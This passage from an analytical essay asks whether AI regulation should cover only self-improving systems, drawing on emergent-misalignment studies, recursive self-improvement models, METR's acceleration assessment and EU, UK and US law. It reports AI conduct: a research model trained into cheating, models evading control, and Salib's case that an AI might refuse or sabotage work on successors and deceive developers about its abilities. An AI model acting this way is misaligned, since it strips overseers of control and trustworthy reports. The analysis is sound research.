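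Language models are trained on many stories about evil machines and can write in the voice of one. To show that a model had a harmful aim, researchers would need evidence that it pursued the aim across different situations, for example by taking steps towards it and trying another way when the first was blocked. A single hostile reply to a philosophical question provides no such evidence. Such a reply also looks unlike Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an AI hides its hostility so that people don't switch it off before it is strong enough to resist.

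Later work makes the effect look less like a single, settled purpose. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment was broad but uneven, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. They recorded the models' internal activity on each question before the narrow training, and could partly predict from it how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. The training seems to have built on tendencies the models already had.

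Zhang and colleagues also varied the pace of training to see if a model could learn the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned in general, but they found no strong example. A company that fine-tunes a model for a narrow commercial purpose might therefore change the model's wider behaviour without meaning to. In both studies, people did the training, so the effect does not require a model to optimize itself.

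The effect may be less likely to arise within a session. According to one referee's summary in the *Peer Review File*, it did not appear with in-context learning. This gives some support to the idea that changes to a model's weights are more worrying than changes to its prompt. For this comparison, it doesn't matter whether the model or its developer changes the weights.

### Why indifference would be enough

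The older argument for existential risk does not depend on AI having a hostile aim. The Singularity Institute feared an AI that was indifferent to people and would harm them while pursuing another goal, as a company that dams a river for electricity harms the fish without hating them.

If the system in this argument also hated people, that would make little difference to whether they lost control, but it might affect whether they went extinct. A hostile system would have a reason to search for a few thousand survivors on remote islands even if they had nothing it wanted and posed no threat, whereas an indifferent one would not. A wish to kill everyone would therefore partly answer the objection that people live in too many separate places for all of them to die.

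People could also deliberately make an AI that aims at harm. Betley and colleagues produced hostile answers by training a model on a narrow programming task, and someone who wanted a hostile model could train one more directly. They could instead give an ordinary agent a destructive goal and let it run. The resulting system would be malevolent in both senses, whether or not it wanted anything in the way a person does. It would still need to be capable enough to defeat the people who tried to stop it, and the agents that companies have disclosed so far are not.

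### Whether misuse would stop short of extinction

The best argument for the restriction is compatible with nearly all of this evidence. People can use fixed-weight models to steal data, and perhaps one day to cause mass death, but killing everyone or taking permanent control is far harder. A biological weapon requires materials, equipment and hands-on skill. Participants in Hong's trial had a stocked laboratory and eight weeks, but only about one in 17 completed the central tasks, which were much simpler than making a weapon. The attackers who used Claude still had to check its work, and AISI's best results came from networks that no one was defending.

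The few people who might want to kill everyone also rarely have a laboratory. Governments have laboratories and trained scientists, but their leaders generally want to survive and to have a country to govern. If such a person did release a dangerous disease, governments could isolate the sick and develop vaccines, and some remote communities might never be infected. AI can help with the defence too, as when Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the espionage campaign.

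This is a convincing reason to think that misuse of today's models is very unlikely to cause human extinction. It is weaker support for the necessity thesis, because the obstacles depend on how much help a model gives. Uplift helps people who want to do harm by giving them abilities that used to require years of training or a large team. A developer could increase that help by training a much better model. A company could also increase it by letting customers order laboratory work from machines, since the customers would no longer need laboratory skills themselves. Self-optimization might remove these obstacles sooner, but they could be removed without it.

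The defence is much stronger for extinction than for a permanent loss of control. A ruler who wanted to stay in power forever would not need to kill many people. Anthropic's report includes attempts to use Claude in surveillance systems that identify and monitor dissidents. Kulveit and colleagues noted that automated forces would also free a ruler from depending on soldiers who can refuse an order. If one ruler or small group used such tools to take everyone else's power away for good, some humans would still be in charge, but most of humanity would have lost control of its future. It is debatable whether today's models could support such a regime for long, or whether any regime could make itself permanent. But such a ruler would have good reason to prefer systems with fixed weights, because one that kept changing itself might stop obeying.

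## What self-improvement would add to the danger

Several routes to disaster do not require self-improvement, but it could make them more dangerous by leaving people less time to respond. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI spent weeks strengthening its controls. If its models had become far more capable in that time, the new controls might have been out of date before OpenAI finished them. Salib doubts that AIs will want to improve themselves, but he agrees that an AI that did so could become steadily more dangerous, and that people might notice too late.

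A faster pace could also widen the gap between the leading system and everyone else. Suppose that AI ability doubles every six months and that one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, so its AI is twice as capable. If ability doubled every month and a half instead, the same six-month lead would amount to four doublings, making the company's AI 16 times as capable. That would make it more plausible that one AI could gain a decisive advantage, which is the first of Vold and Harris's four premises.

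### When research speeds itself up

When AI does AI research, better AI can do more research, but each discovery uses up an idea and the remaining ideas tend to be harder to find. This second effect is well known outside AI. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who found that research effort had risen while research productivity had declined across a range of industries, products and firms.

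A simple growth model combines the two effects. Let *S* be the level of AI software and *R* the amount of research effort. The growth rate of *S* is then

growth rate = constant × *R*^λ / *S*^β.

The return to research effort is λ. If λ is 1, twice as much effort produces progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of the extra effort goes to waste, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work. The rate at which ideas get harder to find is β. When people do the research, *R* depends on how many of them a company can hire. If AI does all of it, *R* rises in proportion to *S*, because software that is twice as good can do twice as much research. Putting *S* in place of *R* gives

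growth rate = constant × *S*^(λ−β).

If λ−β is 0.2, each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If λ−β is −0.2, the next doubling takes about 15% more time. The table shows ten doublings, the first of which takes six months. Together they make the software about 1,000 times better.

| | λ−β = 0.2 | λ−β = 0 | λ−β = −0.2 |
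|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| All ten doublings | 2.9 years | 5 years | 10.1 years |

In the left-hand column, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into less than four years. Nothing physical can do that, so the model must break down at some point, though it doesn't predict where. The right-hand column shows what sceptics of an explosion expect. Software still becomes 1,000 times better, but about seven years later than in the left-hand column. Those seven years would be very useful for testing the systems or strengthening defences against them.

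The sign of λ−β also affects whether one company's software lead over another grows or shrinks. Suppose two companies have equal computing power, but one has software twice as good as the other's. If λ−β is 0.2, the leader's software grows about 15% faster than its rival's, and the gap widens. If it is −0.2, the rival's software grows faster, and the rival gradually catches up. Copying, published research and staff who change jobs would help the rival in either case.

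### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is computing power. AI researchers test many of their ideas by training AI systems, which requires chips. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend much of their time waiting for results, so better software might add much less to research than it does in the model. Buying more chips could also speed up a company's progress even if better software contributed nothing to the research.

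The formula also assumes that AI does all the research. If AI did four fifths of the work instantly while people did the rest at their old pace, research would go five times as fast. Improving the AI further would not speed up research unless the AI took over some of the remaining fifth.

A third problem is that the model represents ability as a single number. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) separates narrow capabilities from broad ones, because AI might get better at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving at other economically valuable work. Such a system could appear to speed up its own development and still be of little use for running a factory or overthrowing a government.

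Cunningham and colleagues built a series of richer models and found that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities in each feedback loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Suppose making AI 1% better raises research output by 0.5%, and 1% more research output makes AI 0.8% better. The product is 0.4, so a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.4%, then 0.16%, and the total settles at about 1.7%, much as the gains of Yudkowsky's compiler did. If the product were above 1, each round would add more than the last. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026, from a rough calculation with existing data, that the loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appeared to be getting stronger.

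Faster progress alone does not prove that the loop is strong. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, if enough contributors work in parallel and share their results. It proposes a stricter test called recursive gain, in which a system helps to build a successor that is better at making improvements. The successor must need less work for a similar advance or get further on the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue through a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next.

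### Programs that rewrite themselves

In 2025, two groups of researchers built systems that came closer to Good's original picture. Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues named theirs the Darwin Gödel Machine, after Schmidhuber's theoretical machine. Unlike that machine, theirs tests its rewrites instead of proving that they help. A coding agent edits its own code, the new version attempts a set of programming tasks, and the program keeps an archive of versions from which later ones can start. The agent's score on a benchmark of real software bugs rose from 20% to 50%. The gains came from better tools and procedures, such as more precise ways to edit files, while the language model's weights stayed the same.

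Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. One of its discoveries sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, cutting training time by about 1%. Gemini therefore helped make its successors slightly faster to train, which is a feedback loop, but an extremely weak one. If a 1% saving produced a model that was even 1% better at finding savings, the next round would save only 1.01%.

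Both systems needed a score that a computer could calculate. Such a score is easy to produce for software that has to pass tests or run faster, and much harder for a research programme whose value may not be clear for years. The experiments show that self-rewriting works where such a score exists. They are weak evidence that it would keep working for long, and they fit El Louadi's observation that gains of this kind had tended to level off.

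### What the companies measure

AI companies are running a much larger experiment on their own staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's systems in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

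In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

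All these figures measure how much AI contributes to the work. The growth model depends on how much faster AI models improve as a result, which the figures do not measure.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on that question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had data on unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the staff held about fifteen interviews and took no payment.

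*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's main findings. METR used an Anthropic index that combines many benchmark results into one score, and found that since October 2025 the company's scores had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

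METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, while stressing that the figure was very uncertain. If the old rate was 1 and the new one is 2, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 without the extra help from AI.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express reports that those using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. Both numbers could still be roughly right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast. METR (2026) suggested another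 explanation in a May survey report, that people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that were hardly worth doing.

#### How solid the doubling is

Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses put the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and that METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

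METR also warned, according to Infobae, that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Further automation, however, could make the estimate too low. Much of the evidence for an acceleration also comes from unreleased models. thezvi notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress was steady apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos.

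Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and used that right on most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. His reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying heavily on METR's judgement.

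In a public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and described exceeding that factor as plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

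Shortly before METR published, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public. Dean Ball, writing on Hyperdimensional, quotes the company's disclosure that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. A company that misleads investors in such a filing risks legal trouble, so the disclosure deserves more weight than an ordinary announcement, although it concerns only what may happen.

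#### Disagreement about the cause

Ball thinks METR ruled out only training compute, which a company uses to make a model, and not inference compute, which it uses to run one. Anthropic's AI-assisted programming, experiment design and data analysis all depend on inference compute. He notes that every leading laboratory has increased its inference compute enormously since METR's baseline period. In his view, AI is speeding up AI research, but only as fast as the company can pay for chips. He also mentions sceptics of the results, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. The sceptics complained that the redacted report lacked empirical rigour and that spending on compute was growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities.

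This is the best objection to reading METR's result as the start of an explosion. If progress needs ever larger sums of money, investors or a shortage of chips could slow it. But the objection still leaves the acceleration in place, and it offers little reassurance while companies keep raising the money. All three critics work for Anthropic's competitors, which is a reason to check their arguments carefully but not to dismiss them.

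Others expect a much larger speed-up. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and cites Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's internal figures and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027. These extrapolations assume that the last parts of research will be as easy to automate as the first. But cautious forecasts have done poorly too, since the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

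METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress within the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this assessment, which had changed several times as its staff received more information. We can't tell from a doubled growth rate alone whether λ is larger than β. The doubling could be a one-time effect of a company first handing a large part of its research to AI, after which progress might settle at the new rate or slow down. Evidence of a feedback loop would have to come from several generations of models, each adding more to the speed of progress than the last.

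#### How testing kept up

The assessment gives some idea of how hard it is for evaluators to keep pace. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, at least one of them while METR's staff were working at the company. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. METR published that judgement on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date.

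The 16-week delay did no known harm in this case. But if progress doubled in speed, models would improve as much in 16 weeks as they previously did in 32. Faster progress would not by itself make evaluators faster, but they could use AI to help them, as METR did when it examined the Hugging Face attack. Ball points out that every leading company's safety strategy relies on AI to monitor agents, improve security and study how models work. AI that speeds up work on more capable models can therefore speed up safety research too. It may not speed up both equally, because people still need time to decide whether they trust the results.

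### A fixed-weight model in a self-improving laboratory

METR's findings show that fixed weights might matter little inside a laboratory. A model can spend months writing training code, running experiments and analysing the results without any change to its own weights. The laboratory can use that work to train a better model, which can then do the same work for a third.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes recursive improvement as a process that can run through AI agents, people, automatic evaluators and computers together, so no single AI has to rewrite itself. It also cautions that greater use of AI does not demonstrate such a process, because each cycle's improvements have to add to the capacity for the next. Anthropic's doubled pace is good evidence that improvements now do this to some extent, but weaker evidence that they will continue to.

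An inspector could examine any model in the series and correctly report that its weights never changed in use. The laboratory improves instead, as with the spam filter and its retraining pipeline. As long as people direct the work, this is only weak recursion, so a defender of the restriction can still say that no disclosed model optimizes itself in the strong sense. But fixed weights are no longer evidence that a model has no part in self-improvement.

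The models also carry forward behaviour that nobody chose. Before the July attack, OpenAI's training had unintentionally taught its research model to cheat. In *Hyster-AI*, Higgins (2026) calls the fear of uncontrollable AI unfounded but acknowledges that misaligned behaviour could spread from self-improving AI into new and more powerful models. People who review each generation closely have a chance to catch it. If a faster pace leads them to review less, a fault could pass through several generations before anyone finds it.

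### Why an AI might not want to improve itself

Salib argues that an AI able to improve itself would face the same problem people face when they build AI. For example, an AI with the goal of making paper clips might build a stronger one to collect steel. The stronger AI might then take apart the computers the first one runs on, and the first could not stop it. Salib uses words such as "fear" as metaphors for how a system with goals would act.

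Giving the successor the same goal would not remove the danger. If each AI gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, the two will compete for metal. Sharing a single score might not prevent conflict, because training can leave a system valuing something that happened to go along with its score. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers trained an AI to open chests in an environment where keys were scarce. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. A paper-clip AI might likewise have learned to value bending wire, and its better successor casting metal, in which case the first AI would lose everything it valued by creating the second.

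Whether an AI recognised this in time would depend on the order in which it gained three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib considers all six possible orders and rates three highly dangerous. He thinks an AI would most likely recognise the risk first, then become able to improve itself, and solve alignment last, because the harder problems seem to include the easier ones. Such an AI would put off improving itself until it had solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress would stall for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". He adds that AIs might avoid an arms race among themselves more easily than people do, because recent work in game theory suggests they would cooperate better.

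Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion with an economic model. In his "jungle" economy, a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one. The model assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. If a paper-clip AI switched on such a specialist, the specialist would be stronger, would want the same resources for something else, and could take them. Gans proves that, under these assumptions, no AI without that speciality would switch one on.

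Salib himself argues that Gans's assumptions are too strong, because an AI might improve without creating specialists and might solve the alignment problem. Gans (2018), in *AI and the paperclip problem*, concedes much of this, accepting that his reassurance would fail if AIs could simply acquire new abilities or control their successors with perfect confidence. He also thinks the greater risk is that a person creates an AI whose goal is to acquire power, and the AI succeeds.

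Salib's version assumes less but is still open to objections. It applies best to retraining, which can change what a system values. An agent that only edits its own tools, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, has less reason to expect its goals to change, although Salib argues that even faster hardware could change them. An AI might also expect its developer to replace it within months, in which case it would gain little by holding back from self-improvement and might prefer a successor it had influenced.

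A more basic difficulty is that the AI may not decide whether its successor gets built. Anthropic's models help build their successors because employees give them that work, and nothing in the argument requires those employees to share a model's interests. A model that objected could refuse openly or do the work badly on purpose. Doing the work badly would slow progress, but the model would then be deceiving its developer about its abilities, which is a separate danger.

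Even if Salib is right, his argument does not support the restriction. He writes that "self-improvement is not a necessary condition for doom", because people might build a dangerous superintelligence without any help from AI. He thinks regulators should pay more attention to the other routes if self-improvement is less likely than most people assume.

### Dividing the risk in two

A short formula makes it easier to see what a defender of the restriction has to claim. Let *C* be an apocalyptic outcome from AI, and *S* the event that AI comes to improve itself. The total probability is

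P(*C*) = P(*S*) × P(*C* | *S*) + P(not *S*) × P(*C* | not *S*),

where P(*C* | *S*) means the probability of the outcome if self-improvement happens.

This example uses invented numbers, not estimates. It assumes that self-improvement has a probability of 0.5, and that the chance of an apocalyptic outcome is 0.1 with it and 0.01 without it. The total chance is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Futures with self-improvement contribute 5 percentage points of this, and futures without it contribute half a point, about a tenth of the total.

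Under the strict version of the restriction, P(*C* | not *S*) is zero. In the example, the total would fall to 5%, and regulators could ignore every system outside *S*. Under the loose version, P(*C* | not *S*) is only much smaller than P(*C* | *S*). The invented numbers already satisfy this, since P(*C* | *S*) is ten times P(*C* | not *S*). Someone who holds the loose version can reasonably spend most of their effort on self-improvement, but they can't treat the remaining half a percentage point, a 1 in 200 chance, as zero.

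If Salib is right that AIs would usually avoid improving themselves, P(*S*) might be 0.1 instead of 0.5. The total risk would then be 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, or 1.9%, and nearly half of it would come from futures without self-improvement. The less likely self-improvement is, the larger the share of the risk that comes from futures the restriction excludes.

The formula also can't show what causes the difference between the two conditional probabilities. In futures where AI improves itself, companies probably also have more chips, more money and more capable models to begin with. Preventing self-improvement in such a future might therefore lower the risk by less than the gap between 0.1 and 0.01 suggests.

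The numbers depend most on what *S* includes. If weak recursion counts, *S* has already happened at Anthropic and its probability is 1, so the strict version exempts nothing that a leading laboratory is likely to build. If *S* means strong recursion, P(*C* | not *S*) covers every future in which people stay in charge of the research while AI makes it two, three or ten times as fast. A defender of the strict version would have to put the risk in all those futures at zero.

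## How existing laws treat systems that change after release

None of the main regimes in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States covers only systems that optimize themselves, although a legislature that accepted that apocalyptic AI risks require such systems could limit its law this way. Existing coverage depends on what a system is for, how much computing power went into it, what it can do, or how large its developer is. Some regimes have extra rules for systems that keep changing, mostly so that developers don't need a new approval after every change.

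### The European definition of AI

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment*, defines an AI system as one that operates with varying levels of autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or content. Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, explains adaptiveness as a self-learning ability that lets a system change while in use.

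Under the EU AI Act's definition, an AI system must infer but only "may" adapt after deployment, so a fixed-weight model meets the definition as easily as one that learns. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition also treat self-learning as optional.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but did not change this part of the definition. The amendments added a list of technology codes, which determine what kinds of system an assessment body may examine. One code covers systems that learn from their environment, and another covers expert systems and other symbolic AI, which can follow fixed rules without learning. The second code would be unnecessary if the Act covered only systems that learn.

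### High-risk systems that keep learning

The Act places detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a safety function in a product. Before selling such a system, the provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against those requirements. *Article 43* of the Act requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification".

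A system that never stopped learning might need repeated reassessment, so Article 43(4) makes an exception. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider defined it at the initial assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. For example, a company selling hiring software that updates its weights every week could specify beforehand what data the software will learn from and how accurate it must remain. Updates within those limits would need no new assessment, but the company would probably need one if the software started judging video interviews as well.

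The Act lets providers of most listed high-risk systems, including hiring software, carry out the assessment themselves. The company in this example could therefore write and approve its own plan for future changes without any outside body checking it before the sale.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. If hiring software ranks women too low, employers will interview fewer of them, and the software's next batch of data will contain fewer women who got the job. Providers of these systems have this extra duty but are exempt from some reassessments. Hiring software is still high-risk if its weights are fixed.

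The 2026 amendments did not change these rules on learning but postponed the high-risk requirements. These requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

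This transitional rule is the closest the Act comes to the restriction, because an older system that stays the same can avoid duties that a changed one must meet. But it is meant to spare companies from redesigning existing products, and a new fixed-weight system gets no such relief. Providers of older systems that learn may also struggle to show that years of learning have not significantly changed the design, because those systems never had an initial assessment at which to specify permitted changes.

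### The separate rules for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with further duties for those that pose "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The 2026 amendments did not change these triggers or duties.

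A fixed-weight model can pass the threshold before anyone uses it, while a smaller model that learns constantly might never reach it. Suppose that training a model took 10²⁴ calculations and that one copy spends another 10¹⁸ a day on learning. The copy would take about 25,000 years to reach the threshold of 10²⁵. It might acquire a dangerous ability in its first month, but nobody could tell from the number of calculations.

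Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the rules for general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, lists loss of control among the code's systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The code's description of loss of control applies whether or not the model improves itself.

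The Act is less clear about models that companies use only internally. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act still excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The text on the Emerging Technology Observatory site also excludes models made and used solely for scientific research. LawAI says that the Act essentially covers only models on the EU market, but mentions an argument that a model intended for that market must comply from the start of its development. If the Act covers only models already on the market, a laboratory could use an unreleased model to build its successors for months without coming under these rules.

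### Adaptivity in the United Kingdom

The British government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, defined AI by two features, adaptivity and autonomy. The government used "adaptivity" more broadly than self-optimization, to describe systems that developers train "once or continually" and that can make inferences their programmers did not foresee. A chatbot that stopped learning before its release is adaptive in this sense, so the definition does not separate fixed-weight models from self-optimizing ones.

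The white paper was a policy document, not a law. It set out common principles for existing regulators to apply within their own sectors. Parliament has not since passed a general AI law, so those regulators still handle most AI regulation.

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) examined the rules for online platforms, data protection and financial services. These rules hold a firm responsible for its activities and assume that its staff know the risks and can control them. Reed and colleagues argue that agents weaken both assumptions. A bank's employee might set an agent's goal, but the agent chooses how to pursue it and may recruit other AI systems to help. The bank may also be unaware of faults that the developer or an intermediary company introduced. An agent can create all of these problems even if its weights are fixed.

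The UK has a certification scheme for self-driving vehicles under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which includes what Reed and colleagues call effectively a driving test. Like the EU's high-risk rules, the scheme gives machines special treatment because of what they do.

### Locked and adaptive medical software

In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished "locked" algorithms from "adaptive" ones. A locked algorithm does not change with use and gives the same result every time it receives the same input, while an adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. The FDA can regulate either kind if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Most of the AI devices the agency had authorised by the time of the paper were locked.

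Adaptive software was harder to fit into medical device rules, because a company ordinarily needs a new review before making a significant change to a device. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, which describe the changes a company intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and how they might affect patients. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without another submission.

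For example, a plan for software that detects bleeding in brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the software still finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a test set. The plan would not cover learning to diagnose tumours. The FDA's guidance allows plans to cover both updates that engineers install and updates that the software makes automatically.

European rules for medical devices are less settled. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* examines whether a learning device that has passed its assessment needs another when it changes as designed. Article 43(4) of the AI Act provides an answer, but Hogan Lovells finds it unclear how this fits with the EU's separate law on medical devices.

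Such plans would be difficult to extend to general-purpose models. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, explain that software with one defined task is easier to evaluate, because testers can compare its answers with known correct ones. A chatbot might draft contracts, write code and tell children's stories, so even a thorough plan would leave out most of the tasks an update could affect. A good score on a general test might be weak evidence of how well the model does any of them.

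### Three American state laws

In July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since adopted laws requiring such reports. These state laws matter more to the restriction than most AI laws because they address catastrophic risk directly.

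California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. The law's definition of an AI model refers to autonomy and inference but, unlike the EU's, does not mention adaptiveness.

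SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
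- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A fixed-weight model could do any of these things. But 50 deaths are far from human extinction, so someone who accepts the necessity thesis could consistently support SB 53. The law shows that California's legislators did not adopt the exemption thesis for catastrophes, but not whether they would adopt it for apocalyptic risks.

SB 53 also covers developers' internal use of their models. LawAI explains that large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from this use, by default every three months. This rule can apply to a fixed-weight model helping to build its successor. However, the law does not specify what an assessment must examine, and a company that assesses the risk less thoroughly will have less to report.

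Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 define a reportable "critical safety incident" the same way California does. Arnold and Llerena apply that definition to the attack on Hugging Face without treating the main model's unreleased status as an obstacle. They also complain that reports on internal use could be locked away in an Illinois agency, which suggests that Illinois collects such reports too.

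| Regime | What triggers coverage | Fixed-weight model covered? | Unreleased model covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Use | Yes | Not during research and testing; yes if the company puts it to its own high-risk use |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Capability, presumed from computing power | Yes | Disputed |
| UK, sector regulators | The activity in which a firm uses AI | Yes | Only if a regulated firm uses it |
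| US, FDA | Medical purpose | Yes | Separate rules apply to studies on patients |
| California, SB 53 | Computing power; more duties for large developers | Yes | Yes, including summaries of internal-use assessments |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers and their models | Yes | Yes, for incidents |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers and their models | Yes | Yes, for incidents; apparently also through internal-use assessments |

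### Approvals that assume an unchanging product

These laws do not exempt fixed-weight models, but many of them work best for a product that stays the same. In the Lawfare article *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that continual learning would undermine rules based on a model's computing power or on audits before its release. A model could gain abilities or lose safeguards after passing its tests, as with Barez's CodeBot.

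Leading chatbots do not appear to learn this way yet, but some specialised products already change very often. Wilf-Townsend mentions the coding company Cursor, which updates its Tab model several times a day. At that rate, an approval that took months would apply to a version hundreds of updates old.

Continual learning would also make it harder to decide who is responsible for harm. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, and a software company adapts it for insurers. An insurance agent then uses it for some time and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent may not have known how to detect the change, and the developer, who would have known how to test for it, no longer controlled the model. The same problem could arise under laws that regulate a company's conduct instead of its individual models, if the important changes happen after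 the company has finished its work on them.

Predetermined change plans cover some changes after release for medical devices and high-risk systems, where the provider can say in advance what may change. The EU's articles on general-purpose models contain no similar mechanism. Wilf-Townsend's argument is therefore a good reason to write additional rules for learning systems, but not a reason to exempt other systems.

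### Incident reports written for systems

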